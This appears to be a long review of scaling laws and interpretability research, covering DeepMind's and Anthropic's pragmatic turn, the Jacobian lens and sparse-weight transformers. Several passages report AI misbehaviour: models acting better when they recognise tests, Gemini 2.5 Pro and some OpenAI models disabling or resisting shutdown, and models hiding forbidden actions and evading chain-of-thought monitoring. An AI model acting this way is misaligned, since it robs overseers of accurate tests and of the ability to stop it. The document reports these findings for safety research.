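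Fable 5.2 also uses a lot of computation at answer time. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the model scored 65 on an index of nine tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, the highest score at the time, but averaged 45 minutes per task and wrote almost four times as many tokens as the median model. According to LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026), the model is worth using only at its high effort setting. Changing the effort setting doesn't change the parameters, so at least part of the model's lead comes from computation at answer time.

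Chinchilla is better evidence about the effect of data, since it outperformed Gopher at a quarter of the size after training on more than four times as much text. For particular skills, the kind of data can matter even more than the amount, as Rathi and Radford showed by filtering medical content out of the training data. The contribution of post-training is harder to determine because the 2026 scores don't include any model tested both with and without it.

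These results are consistent with Sutton's essay, which names search and learning as the two methods that can use unlimited computation. An agent that makes and checks many attempts is doing something like search. The results give weaker support to the idea that intelligence comes mainly from bigger networks, because people designed the inspection loop by hand.

### What the loss leaves out

Branwen gives an example of an error that barely affects a model's average loss. Readers notice at once if a model calls Janelle "he", but always getting such pronouns right, rather than guessing, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. A developer who watched only the loss could easily miss the difference.

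Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but worse on four, including college mathematics, where its score fell from 37% to 32%. A drop that small in one subject could be chance, but the formula gave no way to predict which subjects would improve. Hoffmann and colleagues also compared 25,000 unprompted samples from each model and found almost no difference in toxicity, despite Chinchilla's lower loss.

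In 2020 Branwen extended GPT-3's loss curve to a thousand times more compute and predicted that loss would fall from 1.73 to 1.24. Branwen did not know what a model with that loss would be able to do, and knew of nobody else who did. Branwen also knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers when GPT-3's abilities would appear. Supporters of scaling were right that something impressive would happen, but they had to build the model to find out what. Whether capabilities really appear suddenly as models grow is a separate dispute.

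The LessWrong post *larger language models may disappoint you* raised an early objection that most of the progress had already happened in the smallest transformers, such as GPT-2-small, and that scaling them up mostly removed noise from abilities they already had. This turned out to be a poor forecast of how useful larger models would be, since GPT-2-small could not have done freelance work. It could still be partly right about mechanisms. If large models mostly do more reliably what small ones do, researchers can learn a lot from the small ones, and larger models are needed mainly to make the abilities useful.

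### Prediction as a kind of understanding

Supporters can reply that prediction is a form of understanding. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Boyle's law of gases, which described simple regularities before anyone could derive them. They also point out that technology has often come before theory. Engineers built steam engines before physicists developed thermodynamics, and the engines helped motivate the theory. On this view, someone has to build large models before there is anything to explain.

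The reply is partly right. The 2022 formula correctly predicted what would happen if developers trained smaller models on more text, so it does more than describe past results and explains something about loss. But Kepler's laws predict where a planet will be, which is what astronomers wanted to know, whereas few people care about a model's loss for its own sake. People want to know whether a model can do a job or will behave safely, and the formula has no term for either. It also doesn't describe how the model computes its answers, so it can't predict the effect of disabling an attention head.

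No theory yet explains the formula's measured exponents. Hoffmann and colleagues derive the three terms from general principles, but the simplified theory they cite suggests exponents of about one half, and they measured 0.34 and 0.28.

### Puzzles that Branwen concedes

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), Branwen still considers the scaling view broadly correct but lists many facts it doesn't explain. One is that networks seem to need several orders of magnitude more text than people do. Most of what people see, hear and touch is repetitive, and blind or deaf people often have normal reasoning ability, which counts against the usual explanation that sensory input makes up the difference. Training on images or robot data hasn't greatly changed the scaling exponents either. Networks also often learn about as efficiently as people when both get the same small task, which makes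 the gap harder to explain.

Networks also remain vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. People are largely immune to them, but researchers have worked on the problem in networks for over a decade without solving it. Branwen suggests that training enormous networks at very high learning rates on small, varied datasets might fix both problems, but considers the idea unlikely.

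Branwen is also astonished by how little people have learned about the brain from large models. The models have provided neuroscientists with useful tools and good predictions of brain activity, but essentially no major insight into what intelligence is or how a brain produces it. This is a problem for anyone who expects that building a system will lead to understanding it.

The 2020 argument was that a model that predicts text as well as people do must understand it. Branwen's most damaging concession, made by 2024, was that even GPT-2 was probably better than people at predicting the next token, though far worse at almost everything else. People seem to do better on the tokens that matter most, but a model can apparently beat them on average by being slightly better at the many easy ones. A low loss is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than the argument assumed.

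## The case for studying large models directly

Researchers who study large models directly want explanations as well as performance, but they accept a partial explanation if it solves a practical problem. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic both adopted this approach after years of aiming for much more complete explanations.

### Why Google DeepMind changed course

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team had wanted to reverse-engineer whole networks, but was disappointed by its own and others' progress. When researchers silence part of a network, other parts often compensate, which makes the result harder to interpret. Modern models also work through long chains of sampled text and calls to outside tools, so a single pass through the network is only a small part of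 the computation. Models designed to be easy to interpret showed no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete with leading models.

The team thinks fairly legible structure accounts for the main features of a network's behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics accounts for the rest. Nearly all the successes so far have come from the legible part, and the team is willing to leave the tail unexplained. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast in July 2025, summarises the hope as picking up 90% of the concepts a model uses 90% of the time, with other safety techniques filling the gaps.

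Large models had also begun to show behaviour that people had speculated about for years. Before 2025, almost nobody had seen a model behave differently when it recognised a test. Then Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misbehaviour dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising the tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts and used the difference as a direction representing "this is a test". When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%.

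The DeepMind team considers this an exemplary project because it fixed a broken safety test with a very simple tool and little understanding of the network. The team notes, however, that if the direction contained concepts related to misbehaviour, changing it could have caused the bad behaviour rather than revealed it. They doubt this happened, but a fuller explanation would settle the question.

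### Tasks that show whether an explanation is right

Google DeepMind thinks interpretability researchers fool themselves easily, so it wants every project to have an objective test. Researchers begin with a goal that would matter for the safety of future AI, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested, and then choose a "proxy task", a measurable version of the problem in a current model. The test can be about understanding, as in one exercise where researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it.

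Curiosity can still drive a project, but the team recommends stopping after about two weeks to look for a prediction that would test the new idea. One project compared a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought, with the base model it came from. Their predictions differed mainly at the starts of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider. The base model could also reconsider quite well if someone supplied the "Wait", which suggested that it already had the skill but did not use it at the right times. The researchers then let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which is real progress in explaining a capability without tracing a circuit.

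The team also tells researchers to try the simplest methods first. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's chain of thought and found that two conflicting instructions had confused it, one to finish some maths problems and the other to allow the shutdown. Once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Another organisation later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction, so the explanation may not cover every model.

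The team does not include toy models or small language models such as GPT-2-small on its list of good places to explore. It thinks they are so far from leading models that researchers can easily study quirks that won't generalise. The team doesn't rule such projects out, but it demands a more convincing link to a real problem. The Transmitter's advice was almost the opposite, to distrust any method that hadn't first worked on a toy model.

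### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

The DeepMind team learned the value of such tests from sparse autoencoders, which it worked on for much of 2024. A sparse autoencoder represents a model's activity with a few features out of many, and researchers usually judged it by how few features it used and how accurately it reproduced the activity. The team improved these scores but couldn't say what the improvement meant. A perfect reconstruction would have been very useful, but nobody knew how much a slightly smaller error mattered.

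In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team tried a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt missing from the training examples. The standard tool is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's activity, with weights fitted to labelled examples. The team had expected a classifier that used a few readable features to work better than a probe on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

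The ordinary probe was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A single autoencoder feature couldn't even fit the training examples. About 20 features combined could fit them, but did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports a broader test on 113 classification datasets under four difficult conditions: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and a change in the data between training and testing. On average, the autoencoder probes did worse than simple logistic regression in all four. They did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of standard methods brought no consistent gain. The researchers also hoped autoencoders would be good at exposing misleading correlations and faulty datasets, but they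 then got similar results with simpler tools. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they argue that without measurable improvement on a useful task, it isn't clear whether the field is making progress.

These experiments are strong evidence against using autoencoders to detect a concept that researchers can already label, but much weaker evidence about whether the features are real. Researchers must choose a concept and collect examples before they can train a linear probe, while an autoencoder can find concepts nobody thought to look for. Google DeepMind still values autoencoders for this. For instance, autoencoders revealed that language models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place, and activating the relevant features makes a model invent answers or refuse easy questions. The team reduced its work on autoencoders because the field was investing more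 in them than their usefulness seemed to justify.

### Anthropic follows a year later

Anthropic had been the best-known supporter of the ambitious goal of breaking models down into understandable components and describing how these interact to produce behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

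One reason to study large models directly is that supervising them by reading what they write may become harder. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also has incidents to investigate, including cyberattacks by models on real people and systems, and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led the model to act, which its outputs may not show.

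Lindsey says of the old programme that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Turning internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already uses such tools in production monitors, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Research on very small models has also continued. That same August, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a one-layer transformer at Anthropic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

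*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that explains a model's activations in text. The tool, called a natural language autoencoder, is built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns a list of activations into a written description, and the second reconstructs the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but didn't mention it. The researchers confirmed these findings with independent methods.

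Nothing in the training directly rewards a true description. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical essay, warns that the first copy can invent the thoughts a monitor is supposed to detect, and that nobody can trace which part of the activity produced which part of the description. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) offers a more checkable alternative, a model that writes example texts meant to strongly activate a given direction. Anyone can check this by running the texts through the original model. The texts activated 89% of the autoencoder features held out for testing, but a person still has to work out what the examples have in common.

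### Reading the unspoken steps of a large model

The Jacobian lens is the best example of what this approach can find. It estimates which words a model's internal activity makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) applies the lens to several Claude models.

Let h(ℓ, t) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. If someone nudges one number in it slightly, the numbers in the final layer shift, both at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of these effects, with one entry for each pair of numbers. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and a thousand prompts:

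J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

On a single prompt, the table mixes the general meaning of the activity with the use the model makes of it in that text. Averaging keeps what is common to many contexts. To read the activity h at layer ℓ, the researchers multiply it by J(ℓ) and then apply the model's normal last step, which turns the result into a score for every token:

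lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ)h))

Here W is the model's own output matrix, "norm" rescales the numbers, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The procedure also gives each vocabulary token its own direction in the residual stream.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it shows up in the lens at intermediate layers. To test whether the model used it, the researchers swapped the "spider" and "ant" directions in the model's activity. For example, activity with 3 units of spider and half a unit of ant would become activity with half a unit of spider and 3 of ant, with everything else unchanged. After the swap, the model answered 6.

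Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to compute the animal first and the number of legs afterwards. If the spider direction simply contained some "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

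The researchers also compared the lens directions with the rest of the activity. They measured the model's typical activity for each unspoken concept without using the lens, then split it into the part that a few lens directions could reproduce and the remainder. The first part made up only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28%, and on 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the lens directions at later layers.

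A single swap of "France" for "China" can change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 types of question, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked well for countries and poorly for small numbers. Perhaps the model calculates with small numbers in some other way, or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

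Other tasks don't depend on these directions at all. The researchers gave the model passages in one language and swapped the name of that language for another, such as Spanish for French. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

Finally, Gurnee and colleagues ran an ablation that removed the ten most active lens directions at every position over a range of layers, excluding those for words the model was about to produce. The widest version cut accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to near zero, but barely affected multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification, or finding answers in a given text. Performance on maths problems fell much less if the model could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results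 were then in the text.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these directions to the global workspace, a theory from neuroscience in which the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once, while most processing goes on without conscious access. At a typical position, about 25 lens directions are active, and they account for at most 10% of the variance. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, note several close similarities to the human workspace. There are also clear differences, such as the transformer's lack of any equivalent to the brain's recurrent loops within a single pass. The researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences.

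The method looks for directions that affect a model's words, so the link between the lens and the model's output is partly built in. The results on unspoken reasoning are more impressive because the method didn't guarantee them. The lens is still rough. It has directions only for concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some token positions had corrupted the average, and built a version that filters out most of them and reveals intermediate steps more reliably.

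### "More is different"

The philosophical argument for studying large models directly comes from physics. In *More Is Different* (1972), Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that knowing those laws is enough to reconstruct the world. One of his examples was symmetry. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid that turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second, so over time it spends equal time in each orientation, as the symmetric laws of physics suggest. Larger molecules flip far more slowly. A sugar molecule from a living thing keeps its left- or right-handed form more or less indefinitely, though the laws are the same for both forms. Chemists need the concept of handedness to describe the sugar, and would be unlikely to discover that concept by studying ammonia.

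In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argue against mechanistic interpretability on the grounds that large networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, which people rarely understand by adding up the behaviour of the smallest parts. They recommend starting with high-level patterns of activity, spread across many neurons, that correspond to something recognisable in the model's behaviour. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, who lists *The Misguided Quest* among their own earlier criticisms of the field, called DeepMind's change of course "entirely foreseeable".

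The Jacobian lens fits this argument well. Its directions come from the average behaviour of the whole network, and studying any single neuron or attention head would not have revealed them. But Anderson's argument is a better reason to look for new concepts at each size than to skip the small sizes. He compared small molecules with larger ones to find where the simple description stopped working, which he couldn't have done by studying only sugar. His argument also can't show that neural networks are like sugar in this respect. Cammarata claims in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of parameters. If true, this would make the bottom-up approach look much more promising.

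### Checking partial explanations, and keeping them

Unlike most toy models, Claude has no known right answer to check an explanation against. When a swap fails on 30% of questions, the lens may have picked out the wrong direction, or the model may have solved those questions in another way, and the failure alone doesn't show which. This problem is worse for safety auditors, who want to establish that something is absent. Nanda is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, but thinks that failing to find any "tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

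DeepMind's answer is to plant a known property in a large model, for instance by training in a hidden goal, and then see whether researchers can find it. This is a good answer because it keeps much of the advantage of a toy model at a realistic size, but it depends on the planted goal resembling one that arises naturally. In the exercise described earlier, the investigators had access to training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, so some of the successful methods amounted to a clever text search.

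The other worry is that the next generation of AI will work differently, which is one of Gao's reasons for wanting deeper understanding. Google DeepMind replies that the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble current language models, and that people who study the newest models can adapt when the design changes. Basic research has the same problem, since it is hard to guess which findings will carry over. But the team considers it very important to detect deception in models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, and advises waiting because nobody knows what such models will look like. A theory that didn't depend on one design would be most useful in that situation.

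Another commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thinks choosing projects by their expected impact steers people away from important discoveries. The commenter asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of a theory before inventing it. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

The team acknowledges that facts about a model that is far from future systems are seldom directly useful, so it expects most of its useful contributions to be methods. For example, it valued the discovery that models represent which people and places they know about less as a fact about hallucination than as evidence that autoencoders can find unexpected things. This priority is sensible for people preparing for future AI, but it is less suited to someone who wants to know how models do what they do, because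 it makes the explanation a by-product that researchers may drop as soon as a simpler method performs the task.

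## The case for training models to be simple inside

Researchers who study a finished model have to work with whatever structure training gave it. That structure is usually tangled, because ordinary training rewards only good prediction. A fourth group of researchers therefore changes the training so that each mechanism stays small even if the network is large.

One suspected reason networks are hard to interpret is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. If that is right, an ordinary network is a compressed version of a much larger, sparsely connected one, and it may be easier to train something like the larger network directly than to reconstruct it afterwards.

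### Training with very few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every neuron reads from and writes to every channel, or number, in the residual stream. With few nonzero weights, a neuron can read from or write to only a handful of channels, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over hundreds of them.

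At each training step, after the optimiser updates the weights as usual, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their sign, and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all of them at the start and gradually fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 stays nonzero. A weight that has been set to zero can become nonzero again, because the optimiser still computes an update for it and the program keeps it if that update is large enough. The researchers also let only a quarter of the activations at each point be nonzero.

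Most of the models had eight layers and 2,048 channels, and all were trained on Python code written by larger language models. Cutting more weights from a network of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Enlarging the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made its circuits smaller and its predictions better.

### Finding the circuit for a task

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. In one, it closes a string with a single or double quotation mark. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

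To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node a switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Switching a node off freezes its activity at its average over the training data (mean ablation, which is an imperfect test). An algorithm then adjusts the switches, leaving the model's weights alone, to minimise

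task loss + c × (number of nodes left on)

where c sets the price of a node. A switch is either on or off, so it has no slope for gradient descent to follow, and the algorithm uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The researchers looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted Python equally well. They were sufficient, since the model could still do the task with every other node frozen, but this is unsurprising because the algorithm selected them for it. They were also necessary, which the algorithm had not selected for. Freezing only the circuit made performance collapse, even with the rest of the network intact.

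### How the model closes a string

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its input contains an opening token, either (" or ('. The first MLP block turns this token into two signals:

- a quote detector, which is positive for both kinds of quotation mark;
- a quote classifier, which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

An attention head in a later layer reads both signals. For each earlier token j, the head computes a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ, and the current token supplies a query q. The head's output is

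Σ wⱼvⱼ, where wⱼ is proportional to e^(qkⱼ)

In this circuit, the detector supplies the key, the classifier supplies the value, and the query is a positive constant. The key is high only at the opening mark, so nearly all the attention weight goes there and the output is roughly the classifier's value at that mark. The model writes a double mark if the output is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

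This account took one researcher about a day. It covers the task completely, but not everything these parts do. The circuit uses only 9 of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the head's two channels to the rest of the network. Only some of the nodes keep the same meaning across all the training data.

### Counting brackets by averaging

In a harder task, the model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. The circuit first marks every opening bracket. An attention head then gives all earlier tokens about the same weight, so it computes an average:

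depth signal = b × (number of opening brackets) / (number of tokens)

where b is the strength of the mark. A second head works as a threshold, and makes the model write two closing brackets only if the signal is high enough.

Averaging is a poor way to count brackets because the result also depends on the number of tokens. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give a signal of 0.2b, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05b, which is less than the 0.1b from a flat list with one opening bracket among 10 tokens. The model should therefore close long nested lists with too few brackets. Gao and colleagues found this failure in the full, unpruned model and in dense models of similar ability. They could also make the sparse model close a flat list twice by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it.

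The shared failure suggests that dense models also average, though other mechanisms that weaken with length could produce the same error. The prediction is still impressive because the researchers derived it from a circuit and it held in networks they hadn't analyzed.

The researchers simplified the published circuit by removing parts that seemed redundant and strengthening others to compensate. They warn that such changes can conceal superposition. The circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the omitted parts have another 1,217. It would be hard to find this mechanism without knowing the task in advance.

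### Circuits that the model doesn't use

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker advantage on the third. Drori then gave the pruning algorithm a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The algorithm found about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10. Pruning can apparently assemble a circuit for a task the model never learned.

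Pruning can also find the wrong method for a real task. In a prompt such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the right continuation is "him", which refers to the first name. Drori pruned with prompts that always named one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. The full model can't have relied on that method, because it was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that almost always failed on same-gender prompts.

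Drori blames the pruning algorithm, not sparse training. Drori also set the removed nodes to zero instead of their average, which usually gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. Even so, a circuit's size is weak evidence that the circuit describes the model, and the failure on long lists is much better evidence because it was a prediction about the whole network.

### Explaining one weight at a time

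In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoid the pruning problem by not choosing a task. They set a single weight to zero and record where in a large text the model's predictions change. A language model then writes up to 100 short rules that might describe those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

To test a rule, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies and compute

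recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L_normal) / (L_removed − L_normal)

where L_rule is the loss in this test, L_normal is the loss of the intact model, and L_removed is the loss with the weight gone everywhere. A good rule recovers nearly all the lost performance, and keeping the weight only where the rule does *not* apply recovers almost none. The researchers required at least 75% and at most 25%, and rejected rules that applied to more than half of the text. A weight counted as interpretable if its rule passed reliably on ten new samples of text.

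By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights in the sparse Python model were interpretable, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Those two models differ in many ways. Drori's sparse and dense models are a fairer comparison because they have the same architecture, and their rates were 9.6% and 1.5%. The rules can also show detail within a neuron. One neuron responds to numbers in general, but its nine input weights have separate rules for one-digit numbers, two-digit numbers and so on.

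This is a large difference between sparse and dense models, but 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model still had no reliable rule. Some of these weights may have simple roles that the test missed, because the rules could describe little beyond neighbouring tokens. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

### What sparse weights cost

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as dense models of the same ability. This is partly because graphics chips are fastest when they multiply whole blocks of numbers, and the nonzero weights are scattered too irregularly for that. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for block multiplication are about 16 times faster than those for all other arithmetic.

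The other problem is that the researchers couldn't keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge. More capable models may also do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case sparse training would not produce one.

Nobody in this group expects to train a leading model with sparse weights. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao treats having to train a new model as a downside, but accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean. The hope is for a series of interpretable models that would start with Gao's interpretable GPT-1 and reach the level of GPT-3.

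### From sparse models back to ordinary ones

Gao and colleagues also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one with "bridges". There is a bridge before every attention and MLP block, and it translates the dense model's activity into the sparse model's and back. They trained the bridges and the sparse model together so that each translation would be accurate and a computation that starts in one model and finishes in the other would give nearly the same output as the dense model alone.

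They then picked a channel in the sparse model that recorded the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and sent the change over a bridge to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, they used another channel to make "return True" look like "while True", and the dense model became more likely to write a colon, though the effect was weaker. These tests used two hand-picked channels and one four-layer dense model, so they show that a translation can work, but not that the two models compute everything in the same way.

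*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes extra training that makes attention sparse in an existing model. In GPT-2, the new circuits overlapped with the old ones by only about 40–50%, so the training had partly reorganised the computation. This gives some reason to doubt that the sparse model can explain the original, though it isn't a problem for someone who only wants a simpler model to use.

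Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from the dense weights themselves. They approximate each weight matrix W by a product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

If h is the activity that enters the matrix W, unit i computes zᵢ = h · (column i of A) and adds zᵢ × (row i of B) to the output. Both the column and the row are mostly zeros, so each unit reads from a few channels and writes to a few, and researchers can silence it like a neuron. An algorithm chooses A and B, with a fixed number of nonzero entries, to keep hAB close to hW on a sample of the model's real activity. When the researchers instead split the same matrix exactly into two dense ones, the circuits needed more connections.

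The decomposition replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2-small, using about a third as many nonzero weights as the original. Small errors from the replacements together raised the loss to 3.90, and adjusting the nonzero values on ordinary text lowered it to 3.44. A model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 but needed 2.9 billion tokens, compared with 21 million for the decomposition.

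This is a large reduction, but a network that keeps a third of its weights is still far denser than one that keeps a thousandth. The final adjustment also trained the network to predict text and did not reward it for matching the original GPT-2, so it could have changed some mechanisms. The researchers replaced only one matrix in the much larger Qwen3.5-27B.

### Limiting activity instead of connections

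Other researchers leave the weights dense and allow only a few neurons or features to be active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each MLP block had 8,192 neurons, and only the 8 most active kept their output. A language model described each of 100 neurons and used the description to predict which new passages would activate that neuron. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for random guessing. The circuits were also small, with a median of 12 neurons.

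The price was modest in these models. Across 35 of them, the loss roughly followed

L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the width of the MLP block relative to the residual stream and K is the number of active neurons. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by a factor of 8^0.015, or about 3%, and a block 2.3 times as wide makes up for it. The formula comes from tiny models that read only children's stories, so it may not hold for large ones.

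Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, tested a related design with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Activations must pass through a built-in equivalent of a sparse autoencoder before each MLP block, so the block can't use anything the features leave out. A fixed formula generates each feature's direction, which saves the memory needed to store learned directions, and the network learns to use the directions the formula produces.

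The largest model took 20 billion tokens to reach about the same loss as a dense model trained on 3 billion. Training took an estimated 8 to 14 times as much compute in total as training a dense model, far less than with sparse weights. On three well-studied behaviours, the researchers could flip the model's answer by editing fewer features than with an autoencoder attached to a dense model. But features can be hard for people to describe even when the network uses them. These scored 0.80 on a test of how well short descriptions predict them, against 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of autoencoder.

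### An 8-billion-parameter model with a concept layer

The largest model in this group is Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, placed a layer of concepts between the transformer and its final step. They used an automatic system to label over a trillion tokens of text with about 33,000 concepts, and trained the model to recognise them. The layer also contains about 100,000 unlabelled concepts that the model finds for itself. The score for each possible token y is a sum of three terms:

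score(y) = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

Here k comes from the labelled concepts, u from the unlabelled ones and ε from the remainder. W_y is the model's output vector for that token. Because the score is a sum, anyone can calculate exactly how much each concept added to it. They can also strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

The researchers trained small models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of compute, and found that the layer's performance penalty did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those models also differ from Steerling-8B in data and design, so the small matched pairs are better evidence of how the layer affects performance.

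Interpretability improved with scale on all four measures, including how well the model recognises concepts and how closely a concept's favoured words match its label. Results from small models predicted three of the four values for Steerling-8B fairly well. The exception was the overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts, where lower is better. It was 1.55, while a formula based on compute alone had predicted 2.16 and one based on model size and data had predicted 0.62.

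The concepts account for 88% of the size of the terms in a typical score, but that includes unlabelled concepts, so a prediction can pass through the concept layer without using any concept that a person has named. The layer also explains only the last step. If the model answered "eight" to a question about spiders, the layer could show that a concept such as "arachnids" had raised the score of "eight", but not how the dense transformer below it got from the question to that concept.

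## How completely small networks have been explained

The case for starting with small systems assumes that researchers can explain them. Researchers have largely explained some, including a transformer that does a simple kind of addition, but have failed to explain a network with only 432 parameters. Researchers also disagree about when an explanation is complete.

### A network that learns to add

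Adding a and b modulo p gives the remainder after dividing a + b by p. For example, on a 12-hour clock, 10 plus 3 is 1, because the hand starts again after 12.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113. The network reads two numbers and an equals sign, then scores each of the 113 possible answers. It has four attention heads, 512 neurons and roughly 226,000 parameters. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible input pairs.

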